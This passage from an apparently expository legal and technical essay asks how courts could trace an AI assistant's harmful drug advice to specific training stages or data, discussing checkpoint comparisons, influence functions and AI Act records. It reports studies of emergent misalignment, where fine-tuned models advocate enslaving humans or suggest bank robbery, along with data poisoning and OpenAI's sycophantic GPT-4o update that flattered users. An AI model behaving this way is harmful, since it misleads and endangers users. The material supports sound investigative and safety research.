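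The Munich Regional Court used similar reasoning in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed that OpenAI's models could reproduce song lyrics almost verbatim. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be chance. According to Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, the court held that the models had memorised the lyrics and compared this to lossy compression, in which a file keeps enough information to rebuild a close copy. It also held that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover such memorisation.

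A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, about the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court found that the model did not store its training images and noted that there was no evidence it had memorised any specific work. It therefore rejected the claim that the model was an "infringing copy" under UK law. Getty had dropped its claims about particular output images before the trial ended, and the court did not decide whether training on Getty's photographs was lawful.

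The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court saw lyrics the model had reproduced, while in London nobody had shown that any photograph could be recovered from the model. An English court with evidence like GEMA's might well reach a different conclusion, although it would still have to decide whether weights can count as a copy. Neither ruling is from a top court. In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Clifford Chance hopes that an appeal in the Munich case will clarify the boundary between liability for training and liability for outputs.

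American cases show that failing to extract a text from a model is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out training data and couldn't get more than 50 tokens from any of the plaintiffs' books, although the case concerned whether Meta could lawfully train on those books. Meta had trained its models further to stop them from reciting their sources, apparently with success. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge noted that filters around the Claude models screened what users typed and received. An expert who tests only the public chatbot may therefore be testing the filters. Courts that want useful evidence about the training data should order access to the model without filters, and preferably to a checkpoint from before the anti-recitation training.

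### Proof of use is not proof of cause

If the extraction works and the base model reproduces the 2012 forum post word for word, the patient has proved that the post, or a copy of it, was in the training data, but not that it caused the advice she received. The data probably also contained thousands of accurate pages about warfarin. The assistant might have given the same answer without the post, because of the health company's reassuring conversations or the clinic's leaflet.

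Whether a model has memorised a text is a poor guide to whether that text influenced its behaviour. A model can recite a post that has no effect on its medical advice, and several thousand sample conversations can make it more reassuring even if it can't quote any of them. Clifford Chance note a similar problem in copyright cases, where it is difficult to link an output to one work among billions. The link is easier to establish when a subject appears in only one document. Bad advice about common painkillers is among the harder cases because so many documents discuss them.

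The but-for test depends on what the assistant would have answered without the data, so the patient needs a comparison or an estimate of the data's effect, such as one from influence functions. A company can prepare for such an estimate while training the model. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) records how each fine-tuning example changes the weights and which file the example came from. Nautiyal reports that this added 2.6% to training time for a model with one billion parameters and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion.

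### What the AI Act makes developers document

European law already requires some training records. Article 53 of the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, although models that were on the market before then have until August 2027. It requires three documents that describe the training data:

| Document | What it covers | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Training methods and main design choices; the type, origin, selection and cleaning of the data; the number of data points; computing power | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
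| Information for companies that build on the model | Capabilities and limits, technical requirements, and the type, origin and cleaning of the data | Those companies |
| Public summary of training content | The main sources, on a template from the AI Office | Everyone |

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from producing the first two documents unless the model carries systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. Clifford Chance considers the scope of these duties uncertain and says that most developers keep the exact composition of their datasets secret.

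The patient might learn from the public summary that the developer collected text from a large health forum, because the template includes a list of the biggest web domains that the developer crawled. She couldn't learn from it whether a particular discussion was included. The technical documentation is more detailed, but the Act doesn't require it to include the data order, saved checkpoints or hashes of individual files, so even the AI Office couldn't use it to replay a training run. Authorities also have to keep trade secrets confidential, and the Act gives injured people no right to see the documentation. The patient would have to ask a court for it under the disclosure rules in her own claim.

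The health company's fine-tuning falls far below the Commission's compute threshold, so the company is probably not required to provide any of these documents, even though its 5,000 sample conversations may be the most important training data in the case.

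## Separating the effect of fine-tuning from that of the base model

The health company's 5,000 sample conversations matter to the patient's case only if the assistant would have answered differently without them. The base-model developer will probably argue that its model warned about ibuprofen before it was fine-tuned, and the health company will probably argue that it never did. An investigator who has both the base model and the fine-tuned model can start by giving each the patient's question.

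### Running the same tests on successive checkpoints

In a checkpoint comparison, the investigator runs the same inputs through the base model, any checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and the finished model to find where the harmful behaviour appears. This is a swap test in which only the weights change, so the prompt, the leaflet passages and the sampling settings must stay fixed. Suppose the base model approves ibuprofen in 2% of runs, the checkpoint after one pass over the conversations in 9%, and the finished model in 23%. With a few hundred runs of each, that would be good evidence that fine-tuning made the answer more likely.

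Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, used this method to find out when models become easy to sway. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a remark from the user that the answer is C. They counted a "flip" when a model answered correctly without the cue but switched to the wrong answer with it. They compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with versions that the same developers had trained further to act as assistants. OLMo-2's developers also publish checkpoints from between these two stages. OLMo-2's flip rate was 5.3% after pretraining and 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers.

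The pretrained versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral flipped between 11 and 95 times, and their assistant versions more than 5,000 times each. These counts may overstate the contrast, since a model can flip only on questions it could already answer correctly. Qwen2.5 was an exception, flipping about 5,580 times before assistant training and 3,680 times after. Qwen's developers had used earlier assistant models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, but Gupta and colleagues, who point this out, couldn't test whether it was the reason. An investigator shouldn't assume that a pretrained model is free of the effects of fine-tuning, because it may have picked them up from another model's output.

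Pretrained models complicate these comparisons because they often continue a question instead of answering it, for example by writing three more questions from worried patients. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by asking for a single letter and reading the probability of each option, which works for exam questions but not for a paragraph of health advice. Missing checkpoints also limit the comparisons. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning often starts abruptly. If the health company saved only the first and last versions, nobody can tell which conversations came just before the change.

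### Why first appearance can mislead

A behaviour that first appears after fine-tuning may still depend on something the model learned earlier. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new behaviour or expose an existing tendency, and in both cases the measured rate of the behaviour rises from almost nothing.

Gupta and colleagues therefore also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model calculates as it processes a prompt. They checked whether a pretrained model's activity already distinguished the questions on which its assistant version would later flip. In most model families it did, slightly, and the signal was three to five times stronger after assistant training.

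Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a more direct test. They studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, had developed opposite biases after fine-tuning on different datasets. For example, one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable, went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Anyone relying on a checkpoint comparison would have attributed both changes to the fine-tuning.

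Itzhak and colleagues then used what they called cross-tuning, fine-tuning each model on the other's dataset three times with different random seeds. The two biases that had gone in opposite directions stayed negative in most OLMo-based models and positive in most T5-based models, whichever dataset the models were fine-tuned on. Across 32 biases, fine-tuned models were more alike when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral fine-tuned by others showed the same pattern.

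However, the groups were loose. On a standard measure of how well items cluster, where 1 is perfect, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text was responsible. Some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, so an expert who retrains a model only once could easily get a misleading result.

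Gupta and colleagues attribute the behaviour mostly to later training, and Itzhak and colleagues mostly to pretraining. These findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier version, while Itzhak and colleagues examine why two fine-tuned models differ from each other. Pretraining can set the direction of a tendency that becomes visible only after fine-tuning.

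An investigator in the warfarin case could run a similar experiment with two base models and two sets of conversations. With invented numbers, the rates of dangerous answers might be:

| | Reassuring conversations | Neutral conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's base model | 23% | 3% |
| A comparable base model | 4% | 2% |

The reassuring conversations raise the rate of dangerous answers by 20 percentage points with the developer's model and by only 2 with the other. Most of the dangerous answers would therefore have disappeared if either company had acted differently, so neither can clear itself by blaming the other. This doesn't determine how a court should divide responsibility between them.

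### Estimating a stage's effect without retraining

Each cell of such a table requires another fine-tuned model, and the method that Zhang and colleagues present in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* is meant to avoid that expense. The stage effect is the difference between the model's behaviour with and without the stage, and the method estimates it as follows:

1. During training, the company saves the weights, the gradients (the direction and size of each suggested adjustment) and the momentum, a running total of recent adjustments that also affects the next one.
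2. For each update $t$ in the stage, the investigator calculates the immediate difference $w_{t+1}$ that it made to the weights and momentum.
3. The investigator carries that difference forward through every later update $k$, using a matrix $M_k$ that describes how the update would have shrunk, enlarged or redirected it:

$$w_{k+1} = M_k\, w_k$$

4. At the end of training, after $K$ updates, the part of the difference that concerns the weights is $E_t$. Its estimated effect on the behaviour $\gamma$ for an input $x$ is

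$$\hat\tau_t = \nabla_\theta\, \gamma(x, \theta_K)^{\top} E_t$$

5. Adding up $\hat\tau_t$ for all the updates in the stage gives the estimated stage effect $\hat\tau_S$.

Without momentum or other refinements, $M_k$ is $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate and $H_k$ is the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. In a model with a single weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later update shrinks the difference to 80% of its size, so about 11% remains after ten updates. If the curvature is −2 instead, each update enlarges the difference by 20%, and after ten updates it is about six times as large.

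Calculating $E_t$ takes a lot of compute, but it doesn't involve the question put to the model. The investigator can therefore do it once and reuse the result for test questions about ibuprofen, aspirin or anything else.

The result is an approximation, because it uses the curvature that the real training run encountered, and a run without the stage would have encountered a different one. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the error:

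$$\text{error in } \hat\tau_S \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, L_\gamma\, D_S^2\, \exp(2\eta\Lambda\, n_S)$$

Here $D_S$ is the total size of the stage's immediate changes, $L_\gamma$ is larger when the curvature or the behaviour changes rapidly, $\eta$ is the highest learning rate, $\Lambda$ measures how unstable training is, and $n_S$ is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training.

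To check the estimates, Zhang and colleagues retrained small models with one stage skipped and compared the results over a set of test inputs. The correlations were:

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: handwritten digits, rotated differently in each stage | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CelebA: hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments: toxicity in online comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
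| Chest X-rays from three countries | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.55 means that the estimates account for only about 30% of the variation in the retraining results ($0.55^2 \approx 0.30$). Even a high correlation would not show that the estimates are the right size, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were three times too large. This matters in court because a but-for argument depends on the size of the effect on one particular answer.

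The scores look more useful for deciding what to retrain. Zhang and colleagues divided the CivilComments training into ten stages and estimated which ones had taught the model to rely on words for religious identity when it judged toxicity. The model relied on those words less when they retrained it without the three highest-scoring stages, and more when they left out the two with negative scores.

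Few investigators could apply the method today, because it needs a saved record of every update. Saving this record made full training of two small image models take three to six times as long, although it added only 10–20% to training time when the training changed just a small set of added weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, each matrix $M_k$ would have about $2 \times 10^{20}$ entries, so anyone using the method on a large model would have to treat its layers separately or examine only some of them. The largest language model in the timing tests had 410 million weights, and Zhang and colleagues call the method's use on large models an open research question. Their formulas also assume a simpler update rule than developers normally use for language models.

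The method has trouble with harmful data that is spread thinly. Zhang and colleagues hid poisoned images in a training set. The scores clearly identified the batches that contained them when the other batches were clean, but were much less informative when every batch contained a few. A data supplier whose bad posts about health were scattered throughout pretraining would probably be similarly hard to single out.

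Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the scores as "definitive evidence of individual fault", since a stage can reflect many earlier choices about data, labelling and infrastructure. For example, the health company might have followed the developer's own fine-tuning guide when it wrote its conversations. They also warn that someone could disclose only the favourable results. A court that receives a score for one stage should therefore ask for the scores for all the other stages.

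### Whether late stages are easier to implicate

The error bound grows exponentially with $n_S$, the number of updates that follow the start of a stage. If $\eta\Lambda$ is 0.001, the exponential factor is $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.5, for a stage that starts 200 updates before the end, and $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for one that starts 10,000 updates before the end. Fine-tuning comes last, so the investigator might get a usable estimate for the health company's stage and a meaningless one for the developer's. The evidence would then implicate the health company even if both stages had contributed equally.

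Zhang and colleagues' experiments only partly support their claim that the method is most reliable for late stages. The correlations rise from stage to stage on CelebA, but they are flat on MNIST, and on the X-rays the last stage has the weakest correlation of the three. One reason may be that the bound describes the worst case, and actual errors can be far smaller. The bound also contains $D_S^2$, so a late stage that changes the weights a lot can be harder to estimate than an early one that changes them little.

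Other research suggests that the exponential growth is too pessimistic. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) analysed a closely related method for single training examples. They derived a bound that doesn't grow with the number of updates, provided that the learning rate falls in a certain way and is lower for longer runs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one slightly and trained both in exactly the same way. Changing a single weight very early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change later was not. However, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that tiny changes matter far more in an early,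 chaotic phase than after it.

The beginning of pretraining is probably the hardest period to analyse, and the difficulty doesn't simply increase with every later update. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, which is encouraging for anyone studying a series of fine-tuning rounds. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and some language models became less stable with more pretraining.

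Wang, Song and colleagues trained a model with 410 million weights and found that data had a strong influence at the very start of training, little influence for a long time after that, and a growing influence towards the end. The data used at the start might therefore matter a great deal to the final model, even though its effects are the hardest to calculate.

Cost creates a similar bias, even for an expert who never uses the formula. Repeating the health company's fine-tuning is cheap, but Itzhak and colleagues call it costly and unrealistic to pretrain the same model again on different text. In practice, claimants will be able to use counterfactual retraining, the most trustworthy evidence available, mostly against fine-tuners.

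The definition of a stage effect can also overstate the base model's role. If an investigator skips all of the base model's training, the result is a set of random weights that can't give advice about anything, so by that test the base model is a cause of every answer, good or bad. A more useful comparison is with a base model whose developer took reasonable care over drug interactions. The closest practical substitute is to fine-tune several comparable base models on the same conversations, as in the table of invented rates. An expert who can't do that should state in the report to the court that the base model was not tested, because a missing estimate is not evidence that the base model was harmless.

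### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The warfarin answer at least concerns health, the subject of the company's conversations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the flawed code as educational. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the flawed code as well as on the code itself.

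In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They used 5,400 examples each of medical, legal and security advice, about as many as the health company's conversations. The bad advice was only subtly harmful because its creators had removed anything blatant. Vetter and colleagues then asked every model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another AI model grade the answers. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

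| Model | After bad medical advice | After good medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 0% |

Across all three subjects, the rates were 17–35% after bad advice and at most 0.4% after good advice. The comparison with good advice rules out the possibility that any fine-tuning on medical questions would have had this effect. Larger models are susceptible too. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the rate for a Llama model with 70 billion weights rose from 0% to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice.

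These percentages are rough estimates. With 240 answers per model, the 35% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and Vetter and colleagues trained each version with only one random seed. Answers to eight questions are also weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users.

The base model contributes to this effect as well. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. It identifies patterns of activity, called features, that correspond to characters such as a toxic villain. In ordinary pretraining text, the villain feature was most active in quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misbehaviour. When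 Vetter and colleagues strengthened a similar feature in a Gemma model fine-tuned only on good advice, 62% of its answers became misaligned, more than after any of the bad fine-tuning. It seems likely that models learn these characters in pretraining and that narrow fine-tuning on bad advice makes them more prominent.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This can't be a complete explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about the same effect with supervised fine-tuning of a GPT-4o version that had never had safety training. The starting model matters in any case. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

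A document can closely match a harmful feature without being able to produce the harm by itself, so a match alone is not enough to blame whoever supplied the document. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer examples that an AI model had written from the same material did.

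### What a fine-tuner should have foreseen

In negligence, the type of harm has to be foreseeable. Bad drug advice is an obvious risk of training on careless medical conversations, so emergent misalignment adds little to the warfarin claim. It matters more if someone asks the health assistant about debt and the reply recommends fraud. In a similar laboratory experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about car maintenance. When they told the model they needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

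A company's argument that nobody expected this effect is much weaker now than it was before 2025, when it could fairly have been made. The results are public, several teams have repeated them, and the standard test takes only a few hundred answers. It also doesn't help the company that the fine-tuning was small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that produced the effect with a single, very small set of added weights, which would be far below the Commission's compute threshold.

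A company with mostly accurate data has a better defence. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, and mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. A few careless conversations out of 5,000 would probably not be enough to cause misalignment, although deliberate poisoning can work with far less bad data. The villain feature became more active with only 5% bad data, before the ordinary tests detected anything. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after brief fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. So there is a reasonable case for testing a model outside the subject of its training data after any fine-tuning, but the case for calling a company careless is much stronger if its data was bad.

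The effect is also easy to remove. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Good health advice worked almost as well. If the health company fine-tuned its assistant on a few hundred sensible conversations after the patient complained, the current model might pass every test, and investigators would need the old weights to find out how it used to behave.

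### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI first noticed its models' goblin habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1 and the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The number of mentions did not seem alarming at the time. A larger increase with GPT-5.4 prompted the analysis that led to the "Nerdy" personality. With 66.7% of goblin mentions in 2.5% of responses, goblins were about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it:

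$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

That pointed to Nerdy's system prompt, which asked for playful language. But a third of the mentions came from responses without the prompt, so OpenAI also examined the model's training. It compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, which shows how widespread the preference was, but not how strong.

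OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit had spread, it tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins, and the company then reuses the model's answers as examples for later fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

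| Evidence | What it suggested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions by personality | The Nerdy setting was involved | Users' conversations and their settings |
| Reward scores for answers with and without creatures | Training had favoured the habit | Answers produced in training, and the reward signal |
| Mentions during training, with and without the prompt | The habit had spread beyond the setting | Samples from successive points in training |
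| Search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data | Later training could have reinforced the habit | The dataset |

An outsider would have lacked this access and could easily have looked no further than the system prompt. Even with this access, OpenAI hasn't fully proved the explanation. It reports no training run without the reward, and it doesn't trace the goblins in GPT-5.5's data to Nerdy answers. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. This fits the loop well but could have other causes.

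The case also shows how an investigator could blame a late stage for a behaviour that an earlier one caused. If OpenAI's account is right, an investigator who examined only GPT-5.5 would have found the goblins in its own fine-tuning data, although the source was a reward used to train a previous model. The same could happen between companies if the health company bought sample conversations that another firm's model had written. An investigator who tested GPT-5.5 only in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, might have missed the habit because OpenAI had added an instruction there to suppress it.

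### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

OpenAI was less successful at isolating a cause the year before, when its April update made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes in the update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". If so, the sycophancy came partly from a tendency that existed before the update.

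The account is much more tentative than the one about the goblins. Its conclusion is an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part", and it gives no rates. Comparing the update with the previous version, which OpenAI started to restore on 28 April, can show that the update as a whole was responsible, but not which change was. With ten changes there are 1,024 possible combinations, and an investigator would need a separate training run for each one tested. Flattery is also harder to count than mentions of goblins, because no single word identifies it.

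The account is unusually informative as evidence of carelessness, though. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it before release. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Someone harmed by the flattery would have fairly strong evidence that OpenAI missed a risk it knew about, and wouldn't need to know which change was to blame, because OpenAI had made all of them. If one company had supplied the ratings and another the memory feature, the claimant would have needed experiments showing which was responsible, and nobody has published those.

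## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

A checkpoint comparison may show that fine-tuning made the ibuprofen answer more likely, but it can't show which of the health company's 5,000 sample conversations were responsible. Suppose the company wrote 4,000 of them and bought the other 1,000 from another firm. If the health company has to compensate the patient, it may want to recover some of the money from the seller. To do that, it needs evidence about the purchased conversations in particular.

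If the company already suspects those 1,000 conversations, the best test is to repeat the fine-tuning without them. An investigator who doesn't know which conversations to suspect would have to repeat it 5,000 times, leaving out a different conversation each time. Influence functions use the finished model and its training data to estimate the results of those runs.

### The influence function

Training adjusts the weights until the average loss over all the examples is about as low as it will go. At that point the examples' gradients cancel out, because some examples would push the weights one way and others the opposite way. If one example counted a little less, the weights would settle somewhere slightly different. An influence function estimates how far they would move and how much that would change the behaviour.

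The method comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, derive it roughly as follows, for one example $z$ out of $n$:

1. Count the example slightly more than the others, by an amount $\epsilon$. Training then minimises

$$L(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all the examples and $\ell(z,\theta)$ is the loss on $z$.

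2. At the new minimum, $\theta_\epsilon$, the gradients balance:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, to find how fast the weights move:

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla \ell(z,\theta) = 0 \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

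Here $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the average loss.

4. Each example makes up $1/n$ of the average, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiply by the gradient of the behaviour $\gamma$ to get the estimated effect of removal:

$$\gamma(\theta_{-z}) - \gamma(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\gamma(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta)$$

The rightmost factor, $\nabla\ell$, is the push that the example gives the weights. The inverse Hessian turns this push into a movement, which is larger where the loss is flat and smaller where it curves steeply. $\nabla\gamma$ then turns the movement into a change in behaviour.

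The sign of an influence score is easy to get wrong. If $\gamma$ is the chance of a harmful reply, a negative score means that removing the training example would make the harm less likely, so the example promoted it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, instead measure how the loss on a test example changes when a training example is given more weight, so a positive score marks an example that made the prediction worse. An expert's report has to define the sign before it lists any scores.

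An investigator can also apply the formula to any text $z$, including text the model never trained on. A high score for a forum post is therefore no evidence that the post was in the training data. The investigator has to establish that separately.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a toy model has a single weight $\theta$ and learns from ten sample replies to the ibuprofen question. Four approve the drug and six warn against it. The model approves with probability

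$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

and training settles at $p = 0.4$. To estimate the effect of removing one approving reply:

- The reply's gradient is $-(1-p) = -0.6$.
- The curvature is $p(1-p) = 0.24$.
- The weight should therefore move by $\tfrac{1}{10} \times (-0.6)/0.24 = -0.25$.
- Near this point, $p$ changes by 0.24 for each unit of $\theta$, so it should fall by 0.06, to 0.34.

Retraining on the other nine replies gives $3/9$, or 0.333. The estimate has the right direction and is about 10% too small.

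| Replies removed | Estimated chance of approval | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One approving | 0.34 | 0.333 |
| One warning | 0.44 | 0.444 |
| All four approving | 0.16 | 0 |

The errors for single replies shrink as the dataset grows. With 1,000 replies, of which 400 approve, the estimate and the retrained model agree to four decimal places when one approving reply is removed. The error in the last row, where all four approving replies are removed, doesn't shrink in the same way. Adding up the four separate estimates leaves a 16% chance of approval, although a model trained only on warnings would never approve. A claim against a data supplier usually concerns everything it supplied, so a court often needs the estimate for removing a whole group of replies, which is the inaccurate one.

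Real networks also violate the assumptions behind the formula. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and the Hessian may have no usable inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the curvature. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Bae and colleagues that the resulting estimate approximates something other than the effect of retraining, although it may still be informative.

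### Approximations for large models

For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which would fill roughly 100 exabytes at two bytes each. Inverting it takes roughly $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, which would take about ten million years on a processor that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second. The analyst also needs a separate gradient for every training example.

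One way round this is to simplify the curvature. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, ignores interactions between layers and treats the curvature of each layer $l$ as a product of two much smaller matrices:

$$H_l \approx A_l \otimes S_l, \qquad H_l^{-1} \approx A_l^{-1} \otimes S_l^{-1}$$

$A_l$ summarises the signals entering the layer and $S_l$ the gradients at its output. The Kronecker product, $\otimes$, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature has about 280 trillion entries, while the two factors have 34 million between them. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied a refined version, EK-FAC, to models with 50 billion weights. *TiKMiX* (2025) credits this step with making influence functions practical for modern language models. According to Deng and colleagues, Grosse's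 team still had to reduce the computation by leaving out the attention layers and using word matching to shortlist training texts. Word matching can miss texts that are related in meaning but share few words with the reply.

TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from billions of numbers to a few thousand. Two gradients that point in similar directions usually still do afterwards, and the curvature matrix of the shortened gradients is small enough to invert. Nautiyal calculates that for 100,000 examples with gradients shortened to 4,096 numbers each, the error in comparing any two should very probably stay below about 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is accurate enough to find a strong match but not to rank thousands of weak ones.

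Other methods follow the training run. TracIn compares the gradients of a training example and the behaviour at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and approximates the curvature in each. MAGIC treats the whole run as one long calculation and works backwards from the final behaviour to the importance of each example.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared these methods' predictions with the results of real retraining. They used 400 fine-tuning runs of GPT-2 to check predictions about 50 test passages. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses gradients much as TRAK does. They also used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on biology texts. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest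 scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for tokens chosen at random.

MAGIC's lead is so large that it should be the first choice whenever an investigator can repeat the training. An investigator could realistically repeat the health company's 200 steps of fine-tuning, but the repeat run must end with the same weights as the original. Otherwise, the scores apply to a slightly different model from the one that answered the patient.

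The fastest methods compare the model's internal activity instead of computing gradients for the weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes RepT, which gives each example a signature that joins the activity at the last token of the prompt to the gradient of that activity at the first token of the reply. RepT then ranks training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the harmful reply. Vector Filter, one of the methods tested in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), is simpler. It measures how strongly each training example activates a direction in the model's activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". The paper shows that Vector Filter can be derived from an influence function by dropping the curvature and several other terms. The result mostly measures resemblance and doesn't estimate how training without the example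 would have changed the model.

| Approach | Methods | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified curvature | K-FAC, EK-FAC | Final weights and training data |
| Shortened gradients | TRAK, TrackStar | The same; often several checkpoints for TRAK, and the optimiser's running averages for TrackStar |
| Training trajectory | TracIn, SOURCE | Training data and saved checkpoints |
| Full training trajectory | MAGIC | A repeatable run, with its starting weights, data order, settings and optimiser state |
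| Internal activity | RepT, Vector Filter | Training data and weights; for Vector Filter, the base model's weights may be enough |

### Choosing the behaviour to explain

All these methods need a definition of the behaviour, and changing the definition can change which training examples rank highest. The simplest choice is the probability of the exact reply the patient received, but that reply contains much more than the harmful advice.

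Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model about revenge, and it recommended buying a weapon, with remarks about identity checks, privacy and freedom of speech. An ordinary influence function linked this answer to training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they measured the "evil" direction instead, the leading topics were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and nearly all of the influence came from the harmful half of the training data. If the clinic's assistant opened its reply with a friendly greeting, a search based on the exact wording might likewise mainly find other conversations with friendly greetings.

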